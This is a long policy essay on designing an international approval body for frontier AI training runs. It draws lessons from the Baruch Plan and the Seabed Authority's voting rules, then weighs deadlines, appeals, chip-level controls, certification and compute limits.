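Soviet archives suggest that a fairer voting rule would have made no difference. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, reports that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up American weapons either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

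The documents also show that Soviet leaders paid close attention to how their position looked. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that the country seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway thinks it made sense for Stalin to criticise the Baruch Plan while offering a coherent alternative, whether or not he wanted an agreement.

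In 1948 negotiators discussed a quota system for atomic production. Fixed quotas could have limited a hostile majority's freedom to decide how much atomic industry each country was allowed, which was close to Gromyko's complaint. Soviet instructions from that November dismissed quotas as useless unless governments banned atomic weapons first. A state mainly worried about its economy would probably have shown more interest in quotas.

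The fear of a hostile majority was therefore reasonable but probably did not decide the outcome. Even a neutral Authority's inspectors would have found the Soviet bomb programme. A government secretly training a military AI model would be in the same position, and could complain about voting rules to avoid admitting that it objected to inspection.

### How the Seabed Authority approves a plan

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of humankind. It created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, to control mining there.

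A company needs a member state to sponsor it before it can apply. It then submits a plan of work to the Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts elected by the Authority's Council from governments' nominees. The Commission checks whether the applicant has the money and technical ability to carry out the plan, and whether the plan meets the Authority's other rules, including environmental ones. The Commission makes recommendations on all matters relating to exploration and mining, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 14 July 2026* (2026). The Council, which has 36 member states, decides.

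The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). It has never approved a plan for commercial mining, because the Council has not finished the rules for it.

### Why Reagan refused to sign

On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the treaty by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted no, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. On 9 July President Ronald Reagan announced that his government would not sign. He said the treaty did not assure access for future qualified miners and that its decision-making did not fairly protect American interests.

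The administration feared that the Authority could turn down a qualified American company for political reasons. On paper, the treaty gave such a company considerable protection. The Authority had to apply the same requirements to every applicant and could refuse a plan that met them only on listed grounds. If the Commission recommended a plan, the Council could reject it only by consensus, not counting the applicant's sponsoring government, so one other friendly government on the Council could have saved it.

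The danger lay mostly in the steps around that vote. If the Commission recommended rejection or made no recommendation, the company needed three-quarters of the votes cast in the Council. The treaty did not set the Commission's voting rule. Even with an approved plan, a company needed a separate permit to start production, and the treaty capped total output to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. If the cap was too low to accommodate every applicant, the Authority would choose among them. A hostile government could have tried to obstruct an American company at any of these points without having to win a Council vote against its plan.

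Washington also disliked the distribution of seats on the Council. The treaty guaranteed at least three to the Soviet-led countries of Eastern Europe and one to the largest consumer of the minerals, which was then the United States but might not always be.

Reagan also had objections that better voting rules would not have resolved. The treaty could have required mining companies to sell technology to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. After a review conference, three-quarters of the members could have changed the mining system for everyone, including governments that had voted no. Much of this offended his administration, which believed in free markets and distrusted redistribution by international bodies. Reagan wrote in his diary on 29 June 1982 that he would not sign the treaty even without its seabed mining provisions. If he meant it, American resistance went well beyond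 how the Authority would treat applicants.

### What negotiators changed in 1994

Most industrial countries stayed out of the treaty during the 1980s. By 1990 the Cold War was ending, metal prices had fallen and commercial mining looked decades away. The UN Secretary-General opened informal talks that year. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrides the original mining provisions wherever the two conflict.

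The agreement guarantees a seat to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994. That state was the United States, and because the date is fixed, China could not gain the seat by developing a larger economy. The United States would have to join the treaty to claim the seat.

Members of the Council now also vote in chambers. Four large consumers or importers of the minerals form one chamber, four of the biggest investors in seabed mining form another, and four major exporters form a third. The developing countries among the other 24 members form a fourth. Most decisions of substance need the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and fail if a majority in any chamber opposes them. In a chamber of four, it takes three governments to block a decision if all four vote, so the United States could not do it alone.

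The rule for approving a plan gives applicants the most protection. If the Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council reaches no decision within 60 days, or a longer period it sets, the plan counts as approved.

If the United States had joined and all 36 members voted on an American company's plan, opponents would need 24 votes to reject it, including three of the four in the American chamber. The United States and one ally in that chamber could save the plan even if the other 34 governments opposed it. Two governments could also save a reckless plan this way, which is a usual drawback of requiring objectors to collect the votes.

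| Decision | 1982 treaty | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a plan the Commission recommends | Consensus, leaving out the applicant's sponsor | Two-thirds, with a majority in every chamber |
| Approve a plan it does not recommend | Three-quarters | Two-thirds, if no chamber opposes |
| Adopt mining rules | Consensus | Consensus |
| Change the mining system after a review | Three-quarters of members could bind everyone | Only with consensus in the Council |

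Surprisingly, the first row of the table shows that the 1982 rule protected a recommended plan slightly better than the new agreement did. The new agreement helped applicants more at the earlier stages. It let the Commission decide by simple majority, which made it harder for a few experts to withhold a recommendation, and it made it easier to win approval without a recommendation. It also abolished the production cap, so an approved company no longer had to compete for a second permit.

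The Council still needs consensus to adopt mining rules, so a guaranteed seat would have given the United States a veto over them. No rival could have vetoed American mining plans. That combination best suits a state worried about its rivals, though any other Council member could also block the rules.

Negotiators paired these changes with commercial concessions. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, cut the fees and ended governments' duty to finance the Enterprise. Large contributors to the budget also gained guaranteed seats on a finance committee. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the agreement's success was due to the voting rules.

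### Most industrial states joined

Britain, West Germany and the United States refused to sign the convention in 1982. Germany joined in 1994 and Britain in 1997. Italy, Japan, France, Russia and China joined between 1995 and 1997, and Canada in 2003. The Authority now has about 170 members. The United States signed the 1994 agreement and took part as a provisional member until November 1998, but it never ratified the agreement or the convention.

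The new terms satisfied American negotiators and, it seems, the part of the government that dealt with foreign rivals. President Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in October 1994, and the administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama also supported it. George Shultz, who became Reagan's secretary of state within days of the 1982 refusal, wrote in 2007 that the mining provisions had changed enough to be acceptable.

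Domestic politics is a competing explanation for what happened next. Ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, and by 2012 at least 34 senators had declared their opposition, just enough to block it. Many objected to paying royalties to an international body or to giving it any authority over Americans, however fair its voting was.

The Authority's record with American-owned applicants gives little support to the original fear. In 2013 and 2016 a British subsidiary of the American defence company Lockheed Martin signed exploration contracts with the Authority under British sponsorship. But these are only two cases, and an American company that applies through a close ally is a less tempting target than one the United States sponsors itself. The contracts also covered only exploration, where much less was at stake than in mining.

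### An unpopular applicant gets its extension

The Authority faced a harder test in 2026. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores the Pacific seabed through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsor. In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining under US law, including in international waters. The company soon announced that it would seek a mining permit from Washington instead of the Authority, through an American subsidiary. Many of the Authority's members saw this as an attack on the institution.

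The Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations, but told it to act fairly and let them respond. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes how the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, the first cases of this kind. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber issued provisional orders, leaving the main dispute to be decided later.

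Two days later, following a recommendation from the Commission, the Council extended the contract of the Nauru subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The company had signed the 15-year contract on 22 July 2011, so two days remained. The extension is for five years, according to the Pacific news agency PINA (2026).

Both sides said the court's orders supported them. Nauru's government told PINA that the judges had ruled unanimously for the company. Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining, replied that the judges had neither found a violation of the company's rights nor ordered an extension. It said they had only told the Authority to keep the investigation and the extension separate and to follow due process in each. Many Council members already saw the two as separate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

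The Council had an obvious political reason to let the contract lapse, but Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that it extended the contract because the company had met the criteria for renewal. Some members criticised the decision. This is fairly good evidence that fixed criteria, an expert recommendation and a court can protect an applicant that many governments resent. The evidence is weaker because the orders came two days before the decision, and nobody knows what the Council would have done without them. The extension also gave the company little, since it allowed further exploration but not mining.

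### Washington starts its own licensing

The United States has had its own seabed licensing law since 1980. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Trump's 2025 order revived this route, partly to counter China's influence over seabed minerals.

By late September 2026 NOAA had certified The Metals Company's exploration application, a step that comes before a licence. It was the first such certification since Trump returned to office, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The Center, an environmental group, and a Hawaiian organisation sued over the certification, arguing that NOAA had not let the public see the relevant documents.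 On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

Later that month the administration awarded its first leases for deep-sea mineral exploration, covering 31.5 million acres, for which a private company had bid $6 million. The leases are in American federal waters (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), so they do not challenge the Authority, which has no power there.

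The Authority had not refused an American mining plan before the United States turned to its own law. The companies' grievance was that they had waited for years while the Council failed to finish the mining rules. The 1994 agreement was meant to prevent such delays by letting a member demand that the Council finish the rules within two years. Nauru made that demand in 2021, but the deadline passed in July 2023, and the rules were still unfinished when the Council met in July 2026.

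The 60-day limit was little help, because it applies only to a plan that the Commission has already recommended. Governments that wanted to prevent mining could concentrate on the rules, which any Council member can veto. More than 40 governments oppose mining in international waters for now, mostly because scientists know so little about the damage it could do. The delay they have caused affects Chinese companies as well as American ones, so it does not look like a rival's attack on the United States, but it has held up applicants longer than any vote on a plan. An AI approval body that had to agree on its safety tests by consensus could be delayed in the same way before it received an application.

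### Why better terms were not enough

The 1994 changes met most of the specific American complaints about procedure. They probably helped to bring in other industrial states, and they persuaded several American administrations but not enough senators. A procedural safeguard that satisfies a country's diplomats may still fail if the people who must ratify the treaty object to any foreign authority.

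The United States also had little to lose by staying out of the treaty. It accepts most of the treaty's navigation rules as customary law, so its navy could rely on them anyway. It had its own mining law, and for decades nobody was ready to mine. The Soviet Union could also act alone in 1946, by building its own bomb. A suspicious great power compares the terms with what it can do alone, so better terms are less likely to win it over when acting alone is easy. The leading AI powers can already train frontier models without anyone's permission.

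The United States still faces some legal and diplomatic pressure outside the seabed treaty. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary law still obliges it to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects before it lets a company mine. A cloud of sediment from an American mining site could also drift beyond the licensed area. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority's members unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate in July 2026 and discussed asking the court for an advisory opinion on activities outside the treaty.

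Members may have more influence over the companies involved. Greenpeace reports that The Metals Company's American subsidiary relies on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for technology and infrastructure. Switzerland and the Netherlands both belong to the Authority, so they could put pressure on Allseas though they have no say over NOAA. A government that left an AI approval body would be harder to pressure this way if it had its own chips, data centres and laboratories.

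The concessions of 1994 remain in place, although they did not bring the United States in as hoped. The seat guaranteed to it goes unused, but the rule that makes a recommended plan hard to reject protects every applicant, including the companies and agencies that China sponsors. Members cannot easily change that rule, because doing so would require consensus in the Council.

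## Procedural safeguards for an AI approval body

The 1994 seabed rules make it hard for members to vote down a plan that the experts have recommended, but a hostile vote is only one way to obstruct an applicant. At an AI approval body, a rival could also change the standards, demand the applicant's secrets, leave the application unanswered or keep reviewers' posts empty. Negotiators could write a rule against each tactic. Nearly all of these rules would also make it easier for a dangerous training run to be approved, and someone would still have to judge how dangerous a model was likely to be.

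### Fixed criteria and limited questions

To stop a rival from changing the standards while an application is under review, the body could judge each application by the criteria in force on the day it arrived. It would also publish every ground for refusal and reject applications only on those grounds.

A rival could still write the criteria to disadvantage a competitor before anyone applied, for instance by requiring tests that suit its own laboratories' training methods. Aarne and Petrie consider forbidding rules that favour or disadvantage particular states, but think such a ban would be hard to define precisely. As a more modest check, the secretariat could rerun the previous year's applications under each proposed change to the criteria and publish the results, so that members would notice if the new refusals fell mostly on one country.

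Fixed criteria are risky when the science changes quickly. If researchers discovered a new danger the day after a laboratory applied, the reviewers would have to ignore it, and developers who saw stricter tests coming would rush to apply first. The body could allow emergency changes that lapse after thirty days, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, and apply them to pending applications from every country. A rival that got an emergency declared would then gain a month's delay.

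To keep rivals from using reviews to collect secrets, the rules could limit what reviewers may ask. They could list the required documents in advance and allow one further round of questions, each tied to a ground for refusal. Reviewers would read the code at the laboratory and tell the governing council only their conclusions. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe a related rule at the International Electrotechnical Commission, which manages checks on whether electrical products meet its standards. Countries in its system may not repeat tests that others have already done, which stops them from making the process more burdensome or political. The IAEA also has to protect sensitive information. It shows intelligence from governments to only a few staff, who sign nondisclosure agreements and face punishment for leaks.

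Governments take this risk seriously. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

A reviewer acting in bad faith could put 200 questions into the single round or call every answer incomplete. It would help to cap the questions and have a separate official decide whether an answer was complete. But the same limits would apply to an honest reviewer, who might need to ask more after the first answers revealed a dangerous method. Secrecy also forces other governments to trust the staff. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on checking for themselves, and their draft requires inspectors from both countries at the training site.

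### Deadlines and empty posts

A deadline protects an applicant only if the reviewers cannot extend it alone and missing it has a consequence. Under deemed approval, the training run may start if the deadline passes without a decision. A rival then cannot block the run through inaction and has to obtain a refusal, which other members can examine.

The approval body could get around a decision deadline by refusing an application on the last day for lack of information. The rules could allow refusal on that ground only if the applicant had failed to supply a listed document.

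Deemed approval reduces safety more than the other remedies, because it rewards anyone who can overload the body. If the staff can review 20 applications a month and 30 arrive, ten a month will be approved unread. If one in 50 applications were dangerous, two or three dangerous runs would start this way each year. A reckless government could cause this by flooding the body with applications or by voting to cut its staff.

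The body could therefore use deemed approval only for smaller runs. If the reviewers missed the deadline on a frontier run, the file would go to a reserve panel with its own short deadline. The rules would still need a default in case that panel also failed to decide, and many governments would probably want the default for the largest runs to be refusal. A rival that could stop both panels from deciding would then regain its veto, though this would be much harder than withholding one signature.

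To avoid empty posts, a reviewer whose term had ended could stay until a successor arrived. If governments had not agreed on a successor within 60 days, the secretariat could draw a name by lot from a list of qualified people. At the WTO, the Director-General already chooses panellists when the parties to a dispute cannot agree. If governments did not agree on a budget, last year's amount could carry over and rise with the number of applications.

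Governments would then fight over who got onto the list. A state that liked the current reviewer would also have reason to reject every successor, so the rules would need to limit how long anyone could stay on. The arrangement would probably reduce safety only slightly, but AI changes quickly, and someone whom governments judged well qualified four years ago may know little about the methods in today's applications.

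### Reasons, appeals and recusal

If reviewers had to explain each refusal in writing, they would find it harder to refuse without good grounds. They would name the ground, describe the evidence and state what change to the plan would have won their approval. Stating the change would show the laboratory what to fix and let other governments check whether the reviewers had asked as much of other laboratories. Publicity can work quickly, as when the United States lifted its holds on vaccines for Iraq soon after newspapers reported them.

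The laboratory could then appeal to three judges, who would have, say, 14 days to decide. It is hard to say how much the judges should defer to the reviewers. If they only check that the reasons fit a listed ground and rest on some evidence, a well-written pretext will pass. But if they reconsider the science, they would have only two weeks to study the file and could overrule specialists who had correctly identified a dangerous run.

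Publishing reasons could also show other developers how to pass a test without removing the danger, or give enough detail to help someone exploit it. The reviewers would therefore have to keep some reasons confidential, which would make a pretext harder to detect.

A recusal rule could bar citizens of the applicant's direct rivals from deciding its case. The body would also have to lower the number of votes needed for approval. A rival could still work through its allies, and governments would argue about who counted as a rival. Excluding both Americans and Chinese would remove many of the people who best understand frontier training.

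Rivals also have the strongest motive to find a real flaw. The rules could let them submit evidence and suggest questions without seeing the file or voting. The approval body would then keep some of the benefit of hostile scrutiny, although a rival who cannot see the code will miss most of its flaws.

### One application under these rules

Suppose an American company applies to train a frontier model, and Chinese officials want to delay it. Five expert reviewers, none of them American or Chinese, have 30 days to decide. Each estimates the chance that the finished model could cause a catastrophe despite the planned precautions, and they may refuse the application if the median estimate is above 5 per cent.

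The rules protect the company well at first. China cannot change the criteria because the company has already applied. Chinese officials cannot see the code or extend the reviewers' questioning beyond the one extra round. If they had blocked an appointment, the secretariat would have drawn a name by lot.

Reviewers have to estimate the danger of a model that does not exist yet. They can test smaller models trained the same way and extrapolate, but honest experts will extrapolate differently. If five reviewers gave estimates of 2, 3, 4, 8 and 20 per cent, the median would be 4 and the body would approve the run. Replacing the most optimistic reviewer with one who estimates 10 per cent would raise the median to 8, and the body would refuse the run.

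Nobody on either panel has lied or broken a rule. China would only have needed to persuade governments, perhaps a year earlier, to put more cautious experts on the list. Many researchers sincerely hold cautious views about AI, so nobody could show that rivalry was the motive. An American government could use the same method to promote optimists and protect its companies.

China could also influence the estimates through the evidence it submitted. Its laboratories might test similar training methods and send the reviewers only the alarming results. The body could demand every result from any series of tests that a government cites, but it might never learn of other tests.

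The company appeals. The judges find that the written reasons cite real experiments and fit a listed ground, so they uphold the refusal. The company changes its plan and applies again. With 30 days for review and 14 for appeal, each round takes 44 days, and three rounds take more than four months. If the company made no progress while it waited, a rival that kept training would by then have a time horizon about 2.3 times as long, at METR's recent doubling time.

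*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises a similar problem about an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Governments would nominate the experts, but AI has no discipline as robust as climate science to shield them from political interests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say the science of testing models is still in its early stages. They think many important properties may remain hard to verify even if inspectors are certain they are testing the right model.

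The body could rely less on forecasts by approving the training run in stages. The company would pause a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, and reviewers would test the model each time. A dispute over a test result is usually narrower than one over a prediction. But each pause would give a rival another decision to contest after the company had already spent heavily on the run. A dangerous ability could also still appear between tests.

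### How independent are international officials?

In the example, the decision depends on who the reviewers are, so the company would want to know whether they were really independent. The rules could forbid them from taking instructions from any government, as the IAEA's do, but research on existing organisations suggests that such rules are not enough to ensure independence.

The political scientist Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), compared 53 international organisations. He measured their performance using ratings by five donor governments (Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden), and took much of his other data from an online survey of staff at all 53. His results supported the view that officials do better work when they are free from governments' control in practice, and that formal independence does not guarantee that freedom. He argues that governments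 agree on common goals when they create an organisation, but each is later tempted to use it for its own ends.

Lall also compared two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization. Both have nearly universal membership, about 4,000 staff, and a governing body on which about a quarter of the members serve three-year terms. But when he ranked 50 organisations by their average British and Australian ratings, the World Food Programme came eighth from the top and the Food and Agriculture Organization came fifth from the bottom.

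The study has limits as a guide to an AI body. All five donors are wealthy Western states, which may judge organisations that suit them more favourably. Because the study covers a single point in time, it is also hard to tell whether independence improves performance or governments leave successful organisations alone. An agency can also deliver food well without having to decide between two great powers. Summarising his 2023 book for the University of Oxford, Lall went further and argued that institutions can work only if powerful members are prevented from capturing them.

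He identifies two sources of real independence: certain lasting alliances with organisations other than governments, and work so technical that governments struggle to supervise it. An AI approval body would do technical work, but the United States and China have laboratories whose staff could check and dispute its findings, so the complexity would mainly protect it from weaker states. The body could seek allies among universities and AI companies, although the companies would also be applying to it for approval.

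In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), Randall Stone used the International Monetary Fund's records to study the conditions it attached to loans between 1992 and 2002. He found that the United States got the Fund to limit its conditions, but only for countries that were important to Washington and vulnerable enough to ask for American help. In ordinary cases, governments left the Fund's staff broad authority. He concluded that formal rules based on consensus operate alongside informal ones that give powerful countries exceptional access.

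This pattern would be hard to detect at an AI body. The staff might treat 95 of 100 applications fairly while a great power intervened in the five that mattered most to it, probably frontier runs. A long record of fair decisions would do little to reassure its rivals. The American influence that Stone found was used to help favoured countries, not to punish enemies, but favouritism alone would do damage in a race. If an ally's run took two weeks to approve and a rival's took four months, the rival would fall behind even if the staff had followed the rules in handling its application.

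The United States has far more influence at the Fund than its votes alone would give it. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, reports Stone's observation that the United States "runs the show". Other members may tolerate this because the Fund is worth more to them with the United States as a member. Members of an AI body might accept similar influence from the United States or China, but those two would be unlikely to accept it from each other. Informal practices also change. Stone's *Controlling Institutions* describes any account of an organisation's role as a snapshot, since its procedures shift as states change their strategies.

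### Rules built into chips

If officials are open to influence, governments could use hardware to automate some decisions. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a secure processor that controls what the chip may run. It could, for example, block training above a certain size unless the model passed specified safety checks. These decisions wouldn't require an inspector's signature, which a rival might withhold. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

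In the basic scheme, a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, hold the cryptographic keys. A chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them, and it locks if its current rules expire before it accepts new ones. The expiry date forces everyone to update. Without it, one state could delay updating its own chips and become the only one still able to break the new rules.

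To stop one approver from locking everyone's chips, Aarne and Petrie would require fewer signatures to extend the old rules than to adopt new ones, but they warn that this could allow cheating. An approver might publicly sign stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. With three blocs, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can let all chips lock | Who can secretly extend the old rules |
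|---|---|---|
| One | All three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three |

If an extension needs two signatures, two blocs can pressure the third. Suppose the United States and a group of its allies refuse to extend the rules until China accepts a new set it dislikes. Without an extension, their own chips would lock too, so the threat would work best if they had old chips without the device or had found a way around it. Aarne and Petrie are particularly worried that an approver could secretly break the controls on its own chips and then refuse to sign for everyone else's.

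Adding approvers would make it harder for rivals to use the process against a state. If there were seven approvers and an extension needed four signatures, four approvers would have to refuse together to block one. But a new restriction would need all seven signatures, so the approver most willing to take risks could block it.

To prevent secret extensions, chips could report which rules they were running, and the approvers' signing devices could number each signature so that nobody could approve two conflicting sets of rules. A government could still claim that any chips that failed to report had been lost in transit.

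**A guaranteed minimum.** Aarne and Petrie also suggest that an expired chip could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking. It could still do any computation in a small cluster with slow outside connections, and run models the approvers had already confirmed as safe. They compare this to a bill of rights. Rivals who withheld approval would then do less damage to a state, although its frontier training would still stop.

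A permanent minimum would become less safe over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a small cluster could do what had once taken 243 times as much computation. Aarne and Petrie also expect such a minimum to be very hard to build into the first versions.

Chips could instead require an operating licence from any one of several major states. A rival could then block a laboratory only if all the other states also refused to license it. This would be very strong protection against political interference, but it would also let one lenient government license every laboratory.

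Chips cannot settle the disagreement among the five reviewers either. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could assess every danger by itself, because harm often depends on what people later do with the results. Someone would still have to choose the safety tests and set the standard for passing.

### Certifying regulators

Negotiators could avoid much of this if no international body approved individual training runs. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or projects. National regulators would license large data centres, frontier models (in one example, those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP) and the companies that train them. The organisation would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to export AI chips to those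 countries.

Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, only the national regulator would need to see a company's code, an arrangement they compare to a firewall. To keep governments from using the international organisation for political purposes, they would give seats on its board to technical experts and civil society as well as to states with and without frontier AI.

One proposal would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often avoid punishing violators because of the cost, and under this rule the restrictions would apply by default. But the rule would also make a politically motivated decision to withdraw a certificate more dangerous, because even members that thought the decision unfair would automatically have to cut off trade with the country.

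Similar systems have worked reasonably well elsewhere. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft surely account for much of this. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, found 76 per cent of countries in compliance with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but the effect on money laundering is much harder to assess.

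Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers had more common interests in aviation and nuclear energy than they have in AI. They also expect some standards to depend on knowledge that leading countries won't share. A government could recommend such a standard without explaining its technical basis, but a rival would have little reason to accept a burdensome rule without that explanation.

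An international certificate doesn't stop countries from applying their own tests. The United States separately assesses whether other countries meet international aviation standards and can ban their airlines if they don't. The United States or China could do the same with AI, whatever the approval body had decided.

### Fixed limits and planned exits

A fixed limit requires even less judgement about individual runs. Governments agree on the maximum number of FLOP anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors only check that nobody has exceeded it. Scher and Thiergart chose such a limit to illustrate verification because the field did not yet understand AI safety well enough to work out how an international body would approve a developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.

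Inspectors would first have to find and count the AI chips. Each data centre would then keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trusted. If the unexplained chip time was too short for a forbidden run, the data centre would pass inspection.

A higher compute limit reduces how much inspectors need to see. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, a data centre with 10,000 of them could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, so inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of its time over a year. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take nearly four months, and inspectors would need to account for only about 70 per cent. The calculation ignores runs spread across several sites, which would make the inspectors' job harder.

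Data centres could protect their secrets better by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Operators could use such a group to answer users' questions but could not efficiently include it in a large training run, and inspectors could confirm this without reading any code. Most of the other methods in their report still needed years of research when they published it in 2024, although governments could have begun physical inspections immediately.

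Numerical limits leave less room for political interpretation than verbal ones. Scher and colleagues point to the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Still, in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, because seismic readings gave only a rough estimate of an explosion's size.

A rival could not block a lawful run under this system, and a false accusation would not by itself stop one. The agreement would depend on each side's fear that if it cheated, the other would too. Aarne and Petrie think this fear could be enough to sustain the agreement, because a government that saw a rival cheating could respond at once. They calculate that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in an AI race could persuade both sides to comply. This assumes that winning would be worth about 1.5 times as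 much to each side as the existing balance of power, and that the first to cheat would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. The result is sensitive to these numbers. If winning were worth twice as much as the existing balance and losing were worth nothing, the risk would have to be about 33 per cent.

**Planned exit.** A government may accept more risk of interference if it knows when the agreement will end. Finke proposes a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on those conditions in that time, they could extend the limit for two years or end the agreement. Finke surveyed treaties including the main nuclear ones and the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

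States could manipulate any such condition to keep the limit in place. If the limit stayed until serious AI incidents became rare, a state that benefited from it could cause more incidents. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so a few more might not stand out. If members could lift the limit only after a particular country had joined a shared AI project, that country could keep the limit in force by staying out. Conditions that are easy to check also tend to be poor measures of the danger.

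A fixed end date is harder to manipulate, but it would apply whether or not AI had become safer. Developers would spend the last year preparing for a burst of training, and the limit might end when the models were at their most dangerous.

### Whether the politics only moves elsewhere

A sceptical government could object that rivals would still fight politically under all these designs, only about different things. Under certification, they would argue about standards and whether a regulator had met them. Under a fixed limit, they would argue about where to set it, and under a planned exit, about whether to renew. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a fixed limit would also need regular revision, which would reopen the argument each time.

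Disputes over the training limit are less dangerous to an individual state than disputes over its applications. A rival can quietly delay one application with little harm to itself, but a lower training limit would also apply to the rival's own laboratories. Governments would also debate the limit openly, probably every year or two. Their laboratories could keep training under the old limit in the meantime, so a state could not gain a head start just by prolonging the talks.

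This reply is fairly convincing for fixed limits, provided the old limit stays in force until members agree on a new one. It is weaker for certification, because a certificate belongs to one country, and losing it could shut that country's whole industry out of foreign markets.

Even a fixed limit can favour one side. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the limit were just above the largest American training run, China might soon catch up while the United States could not train much larger models. If it were well below that run, China could not lawfully train on the same scale, while American companies might keep the models they already had. Each government would see the other's preferred limit as an attempt to use the treaty to win the AI race.

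Exemptions could also bring case-by-case approval back. Governments would probably want to allow some runs above the limit, for medical research or for testing safety methods, and someone would have to decide which ones qualified. A rival could obstruct those applications in the same ways it could obstruct any other approval. This would be tolerable if training below the limit remained useful. But if the limit were so low that every important model needed an exemption, the exemptions office would become an approval body and would need the same safeguards.
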